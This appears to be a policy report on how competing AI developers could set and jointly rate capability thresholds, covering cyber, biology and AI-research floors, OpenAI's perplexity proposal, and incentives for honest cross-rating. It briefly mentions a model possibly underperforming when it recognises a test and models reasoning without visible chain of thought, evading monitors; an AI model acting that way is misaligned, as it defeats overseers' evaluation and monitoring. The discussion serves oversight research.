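Requiring the lower confidence bound on a model's success rate to exceed 0.05 would protect against a lucky run. In ten runs, a model would need three successes, which give a bound of 0.067, because two give only 0.025. Mythos Preview would have met this requirement in April 2026, but GPT-5.5, with two successes, would not have. In thirty runs, five successes would be enough.

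Evaluators would still disagree about some models. With ten runs each, the stricter rule would reduce disagreement from 45% to 13% for a model that succeeds 10% of the time, but raise it from 5% to 47% for a model that succeeds 30% of the time. Evaluators could avoid this by pooling their runs before applying the rule, because they would then have only one result to rate.

The floor would also need a new token budget as computing gets cheaper and attackers can afford longer runs.

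Leading models had already crossed the floor in April 2026, so it can't be used to distinguish between their successors. Anterola and colleagues propose higher levels for models that find vulnerabilities by themselves and for models that break into well-defended targets. They suggest measuring the first with CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks based on real software flaws, on which the best systems scored about 20%. But they don't say what score a model would need to reach that level, so evaluators would again have to rely on judgement for the models that matter most.

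### Why biology has no number

Although the companies use similar wording on biology, Anterola and colleagues could not find a defensible number. Anthropic has not always applied even its own wording literally. Anterola and colleagues report that the company wrote in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that its threshold for novel weapons, read literally, would cover "many models already". It rated Opus 4.7 below that threshold because the literal reading did not match the risks its policy was meant to address. An outside evaluator who applied the wording as published would have rated the model above the threshold.

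A numerical floor needs a test that leading models have not already maxed out, that outsiders have validated, and that covers the whole task an attacker would face. For cyber, the simulated corporate network comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. No biological test meets all three. The closest are Anthropic's trials of how much a model helps people, but other evaluators cannot repeat them.

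The results of those trials are also hard to interpret. Claude Opus 4 multiplied participants' scores by 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just below the factor of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. The next model, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful. The groups were small and the published scores had no confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall could be due to chance. A model that recognised the trial as a test might also have given less help than it could.

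In cyber, researchers can check their estimates against breach reports and records of known vulnerabilities. Experts can also estimate how often a hypothetical biological attacker would succeed, but sophisticated biological attacks have been too rare in modern times for anyone to check those estimates against real attempts.

Anterola and colleagues therefore describe only what a future floor might look like. Experts would estimate how much a model helps an attacker, and a computer would simulate many combinations of their estimates. The model would cross the floor if the 90th percentile of the simulated results exceeded a set factor, such as a doubling of the attacker's chance of success. This rule is cautious, since only one simulation in ten would have to exceed that factor. But nobody knows the attacker's original chance of success, and doubling a chance of one in a million adds far less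 risk than doubling a chance of one in a hundred.

### A break in the trend of AI research

Automated research has no single route to harm, so the third floor measures the speed of AI progress instead. A model crosses it if it speeds up AI progress to at least five times the earlier trend for at least three months.

The factor of five comes from OpenAI's threshold, which is a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for "several months". If "several" means three, the company makes 1.25 years of normal progress in three months, a gain of one year. Anthropic's doubled pace also gains one year, but takes a full year to do so. Google DeepMind refers only to progress "substantially accelerating", which is compatible with either. Anterola and colleagues chose the hardest version to reach, because every company has implicitly accepted that a model beyond it needs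 stronger safeguards.

They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Each time a new model beats its developer's previous best, an evaluator divides the rise in the index since an earlier leading model from that developer by the time between the two models, and compares the result with the old trend. The two models must be at least three months apart, so with about ten weeks between flagships, as in autumn 2026, the evaluator would have to go back two models.

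The authors tried this on Mythos Preview, with scores that Anthropic had calculated using its own selection of benchmarks:

- From Claude Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview, the index rose from 145 to 161 in 134 days, a rate of 43.6 points a year.
- From Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it rose from 122 to 138 in 357 days, a rate of 16.4 points a year.

The ratio is 2.7, well short of 5. To reach the floor, Anthropic would have needed to gain about 20 points in three months, more than it gained in the whole baseline period. The baseline would have to be about half as steep to change the conclusion.

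This rule comes closer than the other two to one that every evaluator would apply alike. It also depends much less on a company's internal evidence, because an evaluator needs only index scores and dates. But it achieves agreement by setting a high threshold. A company whose progress doubled and stayed doubled would exceed Anthropic's threshold but never reach the common floor, so the floor would not have settled the dispute between Anthropic and METR over whether progress had doubled.

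The floor also omits Anthropic's condition that automation plausibly explains much of the speedup, so a company could cross it just by buying more computers. Anterola and colleagues respond that faster progress may deserve extra safeguards whatever caused it. They also concede that a company could stay below the line by delaying a release. Because the rate is the rise divided by the time, waiting twice as long to release the same model would halve the rate.

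### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

A language model predicts text one token at a time, giving a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity measures how surprised it is by the token that actually comes next. Suppose two models predict the same two tokens:

- Model A gives the correct tokens probabilities of 50% and 50%. Its perplexity is 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options each time.
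- Model B gives them 50% and 12.5%. Its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four.

Researchers usually report the natural logarithm, also called the loss. It is 0.69 for model A and 1.39 for model B, and lower is better. They measure it on the base model, before the further training that turns the model into an assistant.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using this score to compare developers' models and inform shared safety standards. He also published scores for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, these scores come from a fixed sample of OpenAI's code that the models had not trained on.

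Pachocki's main reason is that new abilities have appeared as the score fell, often ones that nobody had predicted or was testing for. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation at 0.99, that GPT-4 could make good use of step-by-step reasoning at 0.91, and that OpenAI's models began to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics at about 0.76. As the score fell from 0.99 to 0.76, the typical chance given to the correct token rose from 37% to 47%. Pachocki expects further surprises between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

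A benchmark can only test abilities that someone thought of, and strong models soon reach its top score. Perplexity has neither problem, and Pachocki thinks it would work however much of the research AI was doing. He wants developers to agree on a limit that none will cross until they can understand and monitor their models better, for instance by finding a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning.

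On November 30 OpenAI called perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ" and said it should be used alongside other evaluations. The company wants the conditions for passing the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor the models, and accepts that interpreting the standards will take some judgement. Its proposal does not yet specify the first limit, the monitoring milestone or who would verify that milestone, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), which cites Reuters.

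### Are the scores comparable, and what do they miss?

PYMNTS reported two objections to the proposal. Google DeepMind researchers said that a low score does not prove accuracy, and Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, said that different developers' scores are not directly comparable. Neither was rejecting the idea, since the DeepMind paper appeared months before OpenAI's essay and Suleyman supported OpenAI's decision to publish.

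Suleyman is concerned that developers divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give the same probability to a passage, for a total loss of 90. If one developer's system splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other's splits it into 120, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.75. On OpenAI's scale, that difference would look like the progress from GPT-4 to the models that started solving open mathematical problems, even though the two models predict the passage equally well.

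Microsoft could avoid this because it uses the same tokenizer as OpenAI and had permission to use OpenAI's test set. Its MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Suleyman's statement in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. For other companies, Suleyman suggested dividing the loss by the number of bytes in the text, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer. That would give the two models in the example equal scores, but the developers would still need to test on the same text. OpenAI's series may have a similar flaw, because the company changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, as thezvi notes.

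The accuracy problem arises because perplexity depends on both how often a model is right and how well its confidence matches its accuracy. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) shows that a more accurate model can get the worse score. For example, a model that answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time but is always 99.9% confident scores 0.69, because its rare mistakes are penalized heavily. A model that is right 80% of the time and 80% confident scores 0.50, which is better because lower scores are better.

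They also proved that if a common type of model can confidently copy a long enough string of digits, there must be another string that it copies wrongly with very low perplexity. Perplexity is an average over all the model's predictions, so one bad prediction among thousands of good ones barely changes it. They confirmed the effect in a small model trained only to copy and in Google's Gemma 3 4B.

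Those experiments used artificial tasks, so they don't show that perplexity on a large body of code would rank leading models in the wrong order. They matter more for a threshold about a particular danger. An attack can fail because of one mistaken step, so a model that stopped making that mistake might be far more dangerous even though its perplexity was almost unchanged.

Anthropic replied on December 4 with its own loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The most serious is that loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, gives the other two: developers can shift the loss figure by changing how they train the model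 or format the test, and a cap could push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier.

The summary also lists losses beside Anthropic's version of the capability index:

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's o3 scores 22 points above GPT-4o, which has almost the same loss, and 12 points above GPT-4.5, which has a much lower loss. A limit set at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through.

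Pachocki had acknowledged much of this. In his list of weaknesses, reproduced in Mint's *Explained*, he said that companies are hard to compare and that step-by-step reasoning makes models much more capable without lowering their perplexity. He also pointed out that nobody knows the lowest possible perplexity. As models approach it, a small drop could mean a large gain in ability, so equally spaced limits would allow larger and larger gains between them.

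Perplexity does seem to track one safety problem. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models built on better base models can do more without writing out their reasoning. People who monitor a model by reading its reasoning would then see less of what it is doing. This supports OpenAI's plan to tie the first limit to monitoring. But according to the post, architectural changes can increase this ability further, so two models with equal perplexity may not be equally easy to monitor.

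### Precision, risk, checking and gaming

The table compares perplexity with the two floors that Anterola and colleagues could define.

| | Cyber floor | AI research floor | Perplexity limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | High, once evaluators fix the budget, set-up and number of runs | High, if evaluators use the same index and baseline | High for one text and tokenizer, but nobody has proposed a limit |
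| Closeness to risk | Close for one type of attack, in a simulation | Measures speed, whatever the cause | Measures general ability before later training |
| What a checker needs | The model and the simulated network | Scores and dates for successive models | The base model's probabilities for text it has not seen |
| Easiest way to stay below | Elicit the model's abilities poorly | Delay a release | Keep similar text out of training, or rely more on reinforcement learning |

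Companies normally compete for high benchmark scores, but a common floor on any of these measures would give a developer a reason to make its model look weaker. An independent evaluator can counter that in the cyber test by working harder to elicit the model's abilities. The evaluator can't easily counter it when the measure is perplexity, because a base model trained on little code really is worse at predicting code, and the developer can teach it to program afterwards.

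Checking a perplexity score should take far less work than running a simulated attack many times, but it is hard to keep the text secret. Everyone needs the same text for a fair comparison, and any developer who had it could train on it or filter out similar material. An independent body could hold the text and run the measurement itself, if developers gave it access to their base models. Evaluators would then have the same score, but they could still disagree about how much danger it implies.

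For cyber, the simulated intrusion is therefore a better basis for a joint rating, because evaluators can repeat it and success has a specific meaning. Perplexity is more useful as an early warning. A developer knows it before the later training stages, so a drop below an agreed level could trigger a joint evaluation well before release, while the other parties still have time to test. A model like o3 would not meet that condition, so a large rise in the capability index would also have to trigger a joint evaluation.

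## Would competing developers rate one another's models honestly?

A developer that rates a rival's model only once can gain by exaggerating how dangerous it is, but two developers that rate each other's models every few months can both gain by understating the danger. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but neither rated the other's against a capability threshold.

### Two developers and two temptations

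Suppose two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, each have a new model near a threshold, and each rates the other's. A rating of "above" costs the rated developer $50 million in safeguards, delay and lost customers. Its rival gains $20 million from the customers who switch. The table gives the results of one round, in millions of dollars:

| | Birch rates Alder "below" | Birch rates Alder "above" |
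|---|---|---|
| Alder rates Birch "below" | Alder 0, Birch 0 | Alder −50, Birch +20 |
| Alder rates Birch "above" | Alder +20, Birch −50 | Alder −30, Birch −30 |

Alder is $20 million better off if it rates Birch "above", whichever rating Birch gives, and the same is true for Birch. If they rate each other once and care only about money, both will choose "above" regardless of the test results, and lose $30 million when they could have lost nothing.

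Birch can retaliate for a false "above" if the two developers rate each other again. The false rating gains Alder $20 million now but costs it $50 million if there is a next round, so it is unprofitable if the chance of a next round exceeds 40%. Developers that release a flagship model every ten weeks can be fairly sure of a next round. Alder and Birch then both do well by always rating each other's models "below", even when the models have crossed the threshold.

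Honest ratings could also be stable if each developer retaliated only against false "above" ratings. But each honest "above" costs the two developers a combined net $30 million, so together they earn more by being lenient. They could become lenient without discussing it.

### What would make honesty pay

Leniency is riskier if a later incident can expose it. Suppose a dangerous model that Alder wrongly rated "below" has a 5% chance of causing such an incident. Leniency saves the pair $30 million, which is 5% of $600 million, so honesty is better for them only if the incident would cost them more than $600 million together. Incidents have begun to have legal consequences. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

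An incident can't expose a rating that was too high, though. If a rival wrongly rated a harmless model "above", the model would remain harmless, behind safeguards it didn't need.

Public evidence discourages false ratings in either direction. If an institute can repeat a simulated cyberattack with the same model and budget, it can show that Alder's rating of "above" or "below" was unfounded. This works less well for automated AI research, where outsiders see little of the evidence.

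The stakes are lower with more developers. With five, the customers who leave Birch would spread over four rivals, so a false "above" might gain Alder $5 million instead of $20 million. If a lottery decides who rates whom, Birch has only a one-in-four chance of rating Alder next time, so the expected cost of its retaliation falls from $50 million to $12.5 million. Leniency is still more profitable if another round is more than 40% likely, because the gain and the expected cost of retaliation have both fallen by a factor of four. But a much smaller fine, or a smaller risk of embarrassment, would now outweigh the incentive to rate falsely in either direction.

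The decision rule also affects how much dishonest votes can change the rating. Suppose Alder, Birch and a neutral government institute rate Birch's model by majority. If Birch votes "below" and Alder votes "above", both out of self-interest, the institute decides, which protects Birch from a hostile rival. But if Alder and Birch have settled into leniency, they outvote the institute whenever it votes "above", so its presence doesn't protect the public.

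### Why developers still want shared ratings

A developer's safeguards do little good if an attacker can get the same help from a rival's model. Anterola and colleagues collect statements in which the companies acknowledge this. Anthropic describes safety as "a collective action problem", and Google DeepMind expects its framework to reduce risk to society effectively "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection".

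More than 1,200 staff at the companies made a similar point in July 2026, when they signed a statement saying that every company faces pressure not to slow down on its own, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The statement asked the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed. The signatories disagreed about what should follow. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the laboratories to design the tools voluntarily before the government stepped in, while a Google employee thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good.

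The companies have since endorsed some shared checks. In September OpenAI called for common benchmarks of whether safeguards are sufficient, but it opposed automatically turning such standards into mandatory approval before release (Rai 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*). Later that month the heads of six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House, agreeing to have external auditors or evaluators check their controls and to meet regularly to set safety standards (Infosecurity Magazine, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also discussed the idea of an industry standards body (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety*).

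None of this requires a developer to let a competitor rate its models. A company can sincerely want its rivals to meet a common standard and still prefer that someone other than a rival apply that standard to its own models.

### When one developer's safeguards depend on another's rating

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in a capability area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm this and judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

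The consequences of a High rating for OpenAI's own model can therefore depend on how OpenAI rates another developer's model. In cybersecurity, OpenAI would have no rating from Anthropic to look up, so it would have to decide for itself whether Anthropic's model was High or Critical, and it would have a financial interest in the answer.

Suppose Alder has a similar clause and rates Birch's model "above". If Birch adds safeguards, it becomes less competitive. If it refuses, Alder may be able to spend less on its own safeguards. Alder gains either way, so the clause adds to the temptation to rate harshly. Birch can insist that its model is below the threshold and needs no safeguards. A joint rating would settle whether the condition for relaxing safeguards had been met, without leaving that decision to the developer that benefits.

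The requirement to stay more protective than the rival stops two developers from repeatedly lowering their protections in response to each other. If Alder is at 8 and Birch is at 4 on a protection scale from 0 to 10, Alder may drop to 5, but Birch can't then use Alder's 5 as a reason to go below 4. However, if a third developer releases an equally capable model at 1, both could drop to 2 and still meet the requirement.

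With approval from its board and Trust, Anthropic can also cite the risk from competitors' models as a reason to go ahead. Its decision then depends on an assessment of those models, and Anthropic benefits if their risk is rated high.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Changing who chooses, pays and checks a rater can make ratings much more honest. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to submit pollution audits but chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial there that randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system and left the rest under the old one.

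Under the new system:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid auditors a fixed fee, so they did not depend on the plant for payment.
- Independent engineers measured a random sample of about a fifth of the readings again.
- In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while independent measurements found that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems, and the difference remained when the researchers compared each firm's reports under one system with its reports under the other. The reform therefore changed how firms behaved, rather than just bringing in more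 honest ones.

Plants under the new system also reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the worst polluters cut back. Honest reports would have done little for the public if the regulator had ignored them, or if plants had expected it to.

The plants got the first three changes together, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Random assignment and central payment stop a plant from rewarding a lenient auditor. Repeat measurements make a false report riskier, whatever the reason for it.

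That last effect matters most for competing developers. Alder has a reason to misrate Birch's model even if Birch isn't paying it, so central payment wouldn't remove its conflict of interest. Repeat tests could remove the incentive to misrate. Suppose a neutral party repeats one rating in five and always recognises a false one. If Alder gains $20 million from a false "above", a penalty of more than $100 million would make it unprofitable. With five developers and a gain of $5 million, the penalty would only need to exceed $25 million.

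False AI ratings would be harder to detect than false readings of chimney smoke. Engineers can measure smoke from the same chimney again and compare the figure with a legal limit. If an AI threshold depends on whether a model gives "significant" help, evaluators who repeat a test may get the same scores and still disagree about the rating, which makes it hard to penalise anyone for a wrong one. Repeat tests would deter dishonesty best where the threshold specifies a test and a passing score.

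### Credit ratings and the third agency

Adding another rater can make ratings worse if the raters compete to please those they rate. Companies that issue bonds usually pay the agencies that rate their risk of default. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the business for decades, until a third agency, Fitch, expanded.

Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, compared industries where Fitch grew faster with those where it grew more slowly. Where Fitch gained more of the market, the two older agencies gave higher ratings. Their ratings also became less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded and worse at predicting defaults. If companies had just become safer, ratings would have risen without losing accuracy.

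Competition may weaken ratings because it reduces the future profits an agency expects from a good reputation, so the agency has less to lose by pleasing a client today. The study can't rule out that Fitch grew fastest where something else was already weakening the ratings, though comparing industries makes a single economy-wide cause less likely.

A related worry is "ratings shopping", in which a company gets several ratings and uses the most favourable. Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann (2012), in *Tiebreaker*, found no support for ratings shopping in the American corporate bond market. Companies seemed to want a Fitch rating mainly for regulatory reasons. Fitch's rating mattered most when Moody's and Standard & Poor's put a bond on opposite sides of the line between investment grade and "junk", which determines what many institutions may hold. It added little information about default risk.

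Agencies can also soften their judgement to keep up with a competitor, even when the client isn't shopping for a better rating. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found signs of this for collateralised debt obligations, the bundles of debt that did badly in the financial crisis. When a competitor used more lenient assumptions, an agency tended to raise its rating above the result of its own model. Two agencies could then agree on a rating because one had copied the other's leniency.

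AI developers that rate one another would each depend on the others for their next rating, even though none would be a paying client. A third developer would add little protection if it also wanted leniency in return. If two evaluators disagreed, the third would come under the most pressure because its rating would decide the result.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tried in 2025

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests on each other's models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*). Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All the models were already publicly available, and both companies relaxed some of the outer safeguards so the tests could show how the models themselves behaved. One aim was to find blind spots in each company's own testing (Zeff, 2025, *OpenAI co-founder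 calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*).

OpenAI and Anthropic each mostly used tests they had developed for their own models. Anthropic looked for behaviour such as "sycophancy, whistleblowing, self-preservation, and supporting human misuse", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear. OpenAI's tests included attempts to get round the models' safeguards and questions that can lead a model to invent facts.

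The results were mixed for both sides:

- Anthropic found o3 at least as well aligned as its own models overall, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to cooperate with simulated misuse.
- Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, including Anthropic's own.
- In OpenAI's tests of invented facts, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more of them but made more mistakes.
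- The Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions over a user's conflicting ones, but did less well than o3 and o4-mini against attempts to get round their safeguards.

Anthropic praised a competitor's model and criticised its own, so the reports don't look like an attack on a rival or an exchange of compliments. Still, the exercise was a weak test of honesty, because no safeguard or launch date depended on the outcome. Neither company rated the other's models against a capability threshold. They mainly studied how the models tended to behave, rather than whether the models could help someone build a weapon.

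The models were also about to be replaced. According to SQ Magazine, the companies ran the tests before OpenAI launched GPT-5 and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.1. OpenAI warned against exact comparisons because each company knew its own models far better and had different access to the other's. A rating based on such tests would have had the same weakness, since a rival that doesn't know how to get the best from a model may unintentionally rate it too low.

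### The agreement that may have lapsed

In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the companies had discussed a more formal arrangement. According to a Taiwanese account of that report, 聯合新聞網's *Information：OpenAI與Anthropic擬相互壓力測試 找出模型潛在漏洞*, the companies and their lawyers had talked earlier in the year about a legally binding agreement to test each other's models for flaws and hidden dangers. Each would have access to the other's commercial models through the usual programming interface, but not to unreleased models. Both promised not to keep the other's data.

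Later accounts disagree about what happened next. Rai described the negotiations as still under way. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, cites a podcast's summary saying the two sides reached the contract stage but abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. The source for the original report left unclear whether the companies had concluded the deal, and neither company commented. No signed agreement appears to have become public since.

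Even a signed agreement on those terms could not have produced a rating before release. A joint evaluation that started at launch and took seven weeks would finish about three weeks before the next flagship came out. It might reveal a danger the developer had missed, but only after the public had been using the model for most of its time as the company's best.

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI business xAI, went further that month, proposing that the leading American developers and three or four Chinese ones run safety tests on one another's models before release. He argued that competitors would at least be more likely to find problems than a company testing its own models. His rivals had not accepted the idea, according to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*.

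Ehsan also quotes Musk's view that liability "would be enormous" if a developer released a model after a rival had raised a red flag. That would make an honest warning more effective, because a court could later ask why the company ignored it. It would also make a false warning more damaging and give a cautious legal department a reason to refuse the tests. Ehsan argues that this makes voluntary testing unstable, because the first company to join creates a record of known risks and its competitors don't. Requiring every developer to join would remove that disadvantage.

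### What a rival would have to see

To rate a model well, a rival needs more than ordinary customer access: a version that does not refuse dangerous requests, a large computing budget and enough time to learn how to get the best results from the model. To rate it before launch, the rival also needs access to the unreleased model. A competitor could use all of this access to its own advantage.

The most obvious risk is distillation, training one model on another's outputs. A tester that ran a simulated cyberattack 30 times, with a limit of 100 million tokens per run, could collect records of up to 3 billion tokens, some of them showing how a leading model works through a hard problem. A promise to delete the records reduces the risk, but the model's owner would struggle to check that the tester had kept it. The tester's staff would also remember what they had learned about a rival's strengths.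 Competition law may limit what they could be told.

Developers already restrict one another's access over such concerns. In 2025 Anthropic limited OpenAI's use of Claude for violations of its terms of service, according to SQ Magazine. In August 2026 OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying models to SpaceX's coding tool because it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. OpenAI reversed the decision in December after the companies agreed on stronger protections for its models and their outputs, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*. Contracts can evidently ease the problem, but a developer that can cut off a rival's access could also threaten to do so over an unwelcome rating.

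A neutral party could see the same evidence with less commercial risk, since it has no competing model to improve. The table shows how it might replace a rival for different kinds of evidence:

| Evidence for the rating | What a rival could gain | What a neutral party could do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcripts of tests | Material for distillation | Grade the transcripts and pass on only the scores |
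| A version without refusals | Knowledge of where the model and its safeguards fail | Run the tests on the developer's own computers |
| An unreleased model | Early notice of a competitor's next product | Report the rating at launch |
| Internal figures on research progress | Insight into methods, staff and computing power | Read the figures in private and publish a range |

OpenAI's embedded evaluators already receive some of this evidence, and ITPro reports that it can include source code. OpenAI would be much less likely to show the same material to Anthropic.

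Rivals could contribute tests without having access to one another's models. Alder could write a difficult cyber test and give it to a neutral evaluator in confidence. The evaluator would run it on Birch's model, check that the tasks were fair by running them on Alder's model as well, and tell both companies only the scores. Alder would have a strong incentive to look for weaknesses that Birch's own staff had missed, but it could not decide how the answers were graded or what rating they led to.

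## Who could issue a shared rating, and would competition law allow it?

No organisation yet issues capability ratings that competing AI developers have agreed to accept. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body that might do so, and some governments can already test or classify models themselves. Competition law would probably let rival developers agree on tests and let a neutral body publish the ratings, but an agreement to withhold models would be much harder to defend.

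The table compares the main routes, including two that leave the rating with each developer:

| Route | Who decides | Who pays | Who is covered | What happens to a firm that refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Undecided | Probably the founding developers | Probably Google, OpenAI and Anthropic at first | No penalty announced |
| The July 2026 proposal behind it | A standards body under federal oversight | Mostly industry | Any developer of a leading model | Nothing at first; later, no release in the US |
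| White House accord | Each company, checked by an auditor it hires | Each company | Six signatories | Nothing |
| US testing before release | Federal agencies | Taxpayers | Leading developers that volunteer | Formally nothing, but the government has used export controls |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Taxpayers | The most capable models on the EU market | Fines, or an order to withdraw the model |
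| California's SB 53 | Each developer | Each developer | Large developers | Fines, including for breaking its own framework |

### From Hassabis's proposal to an industry plan

Demis Hassabis, who was chief executive of Google DeepMind in July 2026 and is now its chair, proposed a US standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. Industry would provide most of the money, because large-scale testing needs expensive staff and a lot of computing power.

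The body would first use benchmark scores to decide whether a model counted as "frontier-class", and exempt it if not. Developers of frontier-class models would then submit them for review up to 30 days before release. Review would be voluntary until the body had shown that its assessments worked. After that, a model would have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the US. The body would update its tests about every quarter and eventually write secret ones, so that developers could not train for them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

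Hassabis wanted the body running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). In the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026), he said that ad hoc talks with governments about each new model were not sustainable. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei preferred a federal agency that could block releases from the day it opened.

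The Trump administration considered a version under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises FINRA. The White House drafted an executive order, but the effort stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it, according to a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information (李, 2026, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*). The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further.

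On September 15, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Google and Anthropic on a standards body. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies planned to set it up without government oversight, by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

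SAFA does not appear to have launched by early December. Some accounts describe it as though it already existed, but the detailed reports from late September describe a working group still considering who might lead it. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that nobody had set out its enforcement powers.

The working group has discussed four functions for SAFA:

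- supporting tests by third parties before a model's release
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- defining what developers must do to meet the voluntary commitments they have already made
- accrediting independent auditors.

None of these would produce a joint rating. The group has not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. If it only accredits auditors, two of them could follow the same standard and still put the same model on opposite sides of a threshold. SAFA would then need a procedure to settle the dispute. If it runs the tests, it could issue a single rating, but it would need deep access to models whose developers also fund it.

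### What FINRA gets from its regulator

FINRA is a private non-profit organisation funded by its members' fees. It writes rules for brokers, licenses them, enforces the rules and resolves disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). It can do this effectively because federal law requires most firms that trade securities for the public to belong, and a firm that FINRA expels loses the right to most of that business. The SEC reviews FINRA's rules and can overturn its disciplinary decisions, so a firm that thinks its competitors have treated it unfairly can appeal to the SEC.

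SAFA would have neither of these supports under the current plan. A developer could leave after an unwelcome rating, as Sudan left the famine classification system, and keep selling its model. A developer that stayed would have no regulator to turn to if its rivals wrote a threshold to suit their own products.

A government regulator doesn't guarantee strict ratings, however. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) collects complaints that FINRA is lenient towards the brokers who fund it. For example, FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted", which works much like a rating, but it applied the label to no firm in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, using public records of complaints and other warning signs, counted at least 13 that should have received it. SLCG advises law firms that bring securities cases, so its standard may be stricter than a neutral observer's,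 but a small difference in standards can't easily explain the gap between 13 and zero. A former head of enforcement at FINRA also thinks its fines are so low that some large brokerages find them cheaper than complying.

### Would an industry body be better than none?

The main argument for SAFA is that it could start soon and hire people who understand the models. The obvious alternative in the US is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing institute. Some people in the working group think CAISI lacks the resources to test increasingly complex models. It has also had trouble keeping a director. The administration replaced its first choice because he had once worked for Anthropic, and his successor resigned in July after about three months. An industry-funded body could pay for more staff and computing power, and its budget and leadership would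 depend less on disputes inside the White House.

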